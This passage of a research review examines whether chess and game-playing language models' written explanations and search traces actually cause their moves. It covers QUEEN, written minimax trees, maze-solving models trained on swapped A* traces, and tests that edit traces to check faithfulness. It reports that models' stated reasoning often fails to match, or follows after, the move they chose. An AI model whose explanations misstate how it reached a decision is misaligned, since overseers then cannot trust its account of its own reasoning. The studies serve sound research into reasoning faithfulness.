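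*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the templates with a language model, Llama 3.3. When a user asks a question, such as why the agent went left, the model identifies the type of question and the position, action or path it concerns. A rule then checks whether the recorded tree contains enough evidence to answer it. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from that position. The model then writes an answer from the visit counts, mean values and risks in the tree.

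The researchers tested the system with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The model identified the position correctly in 20 cases and the action in 15. The evidence rule was right every time. In 15 of the 21 cases, the answer mentioned all the facts the researchers looked for, but they checked only for mentions, so an answer with a wrong number could pass.

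Their sample answer correctly states that moving left had the highest mean value, −0.733 after 363 visits. But it also states that the agent rejected moving down as too risky, and it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so if the lower figure is right, moving down was safer. A reader with access to the search tree could check which figure is right.

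The extra simulations, like any new search of a rejected move, do not show what the agent had computed when it chose. If a user asks why the agent rejected a move, the faithful answer may be that the original search hardly examined it.

### QUEEN: a line without a search

Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, a chess model that joins Leela's BT5 network to a small language model. Extra layers let the language model use Leela's activations as it writes. QUEEN has no search tree to describe, but for a given position it produces a few paragraphs of analysis, a best move, a principal variation and an evaluation.

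The joined model first learned to read Leela's activations by answering questions, such as which captures are possible now or after a given sequence of up to eight moves. It then learned the format of an explanation from about 8,600 examples by the language model GPT-5.6-Sol. After that came seven rounds of training on explanations built from its own analysis:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. If Stockfish rates all three as mistakes, its own choice replaces the worst.
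2. The model explains each of the three resulting positions separately. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure starts again from that position.
3. A numerical rule picks the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation. If the opponent's evaluations after the three moves are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68, it picks the first.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the original position, which must recommend the move that the rule picked.
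5. The researchers compare the new line with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. They discard the new explanation if its move there is illegal or worse according to Stockfish, and train the model on the rest.

The procedure resembles the Bellman update in the discussion of MuZero, but it passes back explanations as well as values from later positions. The trained model learns to write in one pass what previously required writing four analyses and merging them. Its estimated Lichess blitz rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds, with one drop from 2539 to 2434. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 on the same scale.

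Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version whose first examples came from a real search. A program built small alpha-beta trees, added plausible human mistakes, and described the lines with templates. It rated one line above another only when the branches it had presented justified this. After three rounds, this version had a rating of 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version at the same stage. Its early training examples explained recorded trees, but the trained model writes similar text that is not based on a tree.

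### What QUEEN's scores measure

Bhaskar and colleagues judge an explanation by its accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They measure accuracy by playing strength and substantiation by the share of predicted lines without a mistake. They count a move as a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol scores the explanations for coherence from 1 to 5.

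| Measure | QUEEN | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: estimated rating from 32 games | 2697 | 2071 |
| Substantiation: lines without a mistake, tactical puzzles | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Substantiation: lines without a mistake, ordinary positions | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Coherence: moves and variations | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| Coherence: chess concepts | 2.76 | 3.61 |
| Coherence: fluency | 4.45 | 4.99 |

The coherence scores should be treated with some caution because the judge was also one of the competitors. More importantly, none of the measures shows that the stated line caused the move. A program could play the first choice of Leela's policy network, get the best continuation from Stockfish, and have a language model explain the line in fluent prose. It could score well on all three measures even though it chose every move before it had a line.

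The substantiation results suggest that QUEEN's moves do not depend entirely on its lines. Its first move was sound in 91.6% of the tactical puzzles, but the whole line was sound in only 68.8%. In nearly a quarter of the puzzles, QUEEN found a sound first move but supported it with a line that contained a later mistake.

The order of the text supports the same conclusion. In the examples Bhaskar and colleagues print, the best move comes before the line. A language model writes from left to right, so later words cannot have influenced the move it has already named. The model may have worked out part of the line in its activations beforehand, since Leela's network shows signs of look-ahead, but the printed line is not evidence that it did.

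Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN merely copies Leela's preferred move and explains it afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8%. This makes simple copying unlikely, although disagreement is easy when several moves are almost equally good. The result also doesn't show whether QUEEN chooses its move because of the predicted line.

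QUEEN is also weaker than the Leela network inside it. Bhaskar and colleagues see this gap as a form of "verbalization debt", a term from *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026). In that study, a version of a chess language model that received another network's output as text did worse than a version that received it as vectors. If words lose information that matters for choosing a move, an explanation in words may omit some of the reasons for the move.

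### Search trees written as text

A written line is more plausibly a cause of the move if the model writes it before choosing. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to work this way. It lists the legal moves with their values, writes out the positions after the most promising ones, evaluates the replies, carries the results back by minimax, and then gives its move. The user sets the depth and breadth of the tree in the prompt.

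The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when asked for larger trees. In one example, it initially rated a move to d6 highest. After exploring three lines one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

The written tree is much stronger evidence than QUEEN's explanations, because it comes before the move and the move sometimes changes after it. But in AlphaZero a fixed rule turns the numbers in the tree into a move, whereas here the same network writes both the tree and the move, and nothing forces them to agree. An observer can at least work out the minimax choice from the written values and compare it with the move. Even if the two always matched, the network might have chosen its move early and written a tree to fit.

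Training affects how well a model's written reasoning matches its move. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained one chess language model mainly on single best moves and another mainly on lines of four to six plies. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for good answers, to train both to write out their reasoning before a move. The model trained on single moves played somewhat better, but its reasoning often had little to do with its choice. In one case it discussed moving the king and activating the rooks, then pushed a pawn to b3. The model trained on lines mostly kept its reasoning and moves consistent. Another language model judged this consistency, which does not establish whether the reasoning produced the move.

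### Training on the wrong traces

If an agent plays better after writing more text, that does not show that the content of the text matters. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Beyond Semantics*, using language models that find paths through mazes on a 30×30 grid. The models' training examples came from A*, an algorithm that repeatedly explores the candidate square with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each example has a trace, which lists every square that A* adds to its candidates or explores, with both distances, followed by the final path.

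The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on traces swapped between mazes. In the swapped examples, the path was correct for the maze, but the search before it came from a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a valid path in new mazes of the type it had trained on.

| Text before the path in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|
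| None | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Writing a trace helped a lot in the mazes without loops, but the trace did not have to be about the maze being solved. When models trained on swapped traces produced a correct path, the trace before it was never a valid search. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that using a consistent kind of text matters more than what the text means. In a smaller experiment, mixing correct and swapped traces gave worse results than using either kind alone.

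In one case, reinforcement learning further weakened the link between written search traces and answers. The training rewarded correct paths, and in mazes with random walls it raised the success rate of the model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%. Among the model's correct paths, however, the share with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Some models may still use their written search. The models trained on swapped traces are different networks from those trained on correct ones, and networks can reach the same answers in different ways. In the mazes without loops, 97.7% of the correct paths from the model trained on correct traces came after a valid trace that led to the same path. An observer who read such a trace could predict the path very well. To find out whether the model also used the trace to find the path, researchers would have to change the trace and see what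 path the model then produced.

The maze results show that a model can gain from writing a search that is irrelevant to its problem. So the fact that Schultz and colleagues' chess model became stronger as its written trees grew is weaker evidence that it uses them. The maze experiments used small models on single-player puzzles, though, so they don't show that the chess model gained in this way.

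### Altering the tree or the line

A researcher can test whether an explanation written from a recorded tree is faithful by altering the tree and asking for the explanation again. In the FrozenLake example, the researcher could lower the recorded risk of going right from 60% to 10% and change nothing else. A faithful explanation would no longer give that risk as a reason against going right. The researcher should also ask several times about the unaltered tree, because a language model's reasons may vary by chance.

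This checks whether the explanation matches the search tree, but a matching explanation may still single out a statistic that did not decide the move. To test the Gomoku explanation, a researcher could repeat the search without the second statistic. If the agent still chose the same move, that statistic was probably not the reason.

When a language model writes its own search tree, a researcher can test whether the model relies on it by editing the text before the model answers. Suppose the tree ends with move A at +0.6 and move B at +0.2. The researcher changes A's value to −0.5, adjusts the values that depend on it, and lets the model continue. A model that relies on the tree should now choose B. Lowering A's value only to +0.5 should not change the choice, so this smaller edit checks whether any edit at all disturbs the model. Schultz and colleagues did not report such a test.

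In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) measured how GPT-4.1-mini's explanations of chess endgames affected the way another model, Qwen2.5-32B, ranked the legal moves in 50 puzzles. Qwen ranked GPT's move first in 8% of puzzles when it saw only the board, in 50% when it also saw GPT's short explanation, and in 12% when the moves and squares were removed from that explanation. Most of the effect therefore came from naming the move. When Qwen saw a short explanation from an unrelated puzzle, the share of puzzles with the correct move in its top three fell from 42% to 26%.

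So even irrelevant text can influence a choice of move. But Qwen was reading GPT's explanations, so the experiment does not show that GPT's explanations influenced GPT's own moves. Parfenova also shifted a king or a pawn in 25 puzzles. GPT's move changed in 96% of the altered positions, and the wording of its explanations usually changed too. This test cannot show that the explanation influenced the move, because each could depend on the board separately.

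The choice of edit also matters. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) studied a chess language model that reasons in vectors instead of words before it moves. Replacing these vectors with noise or with one fixed vector did not change how often the model made legal moves, but replacing them with zeros cut legal moves from 61% to 9%. He measured only legality, so the noise and the fixed vector may still have changed which legal moves the model played. The result with zeros alone would have suggested that the model depended on what the vectors contained. Replacing a written line with another plausible one is therefore a better test than deleting it.

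A model may also ignore an altered line because it recognises the line as wrong, for example when a researcher inserts a reply that loses a queen for nothing. The edits should therefore be hard to detect, and the researcher should count how often the model's move changes across many positions.

QUEEN would need a different procedure because it states its move before it writes the line. A researcher could make it write the line first, but that would test a different way of using the model. The researcher could instead leave the text unchanged and alter the activations that encode a later move in the line, as in the patching experiments on Leela. If this also changed the first move, QUEEN would have used information about the later move before writing the line.
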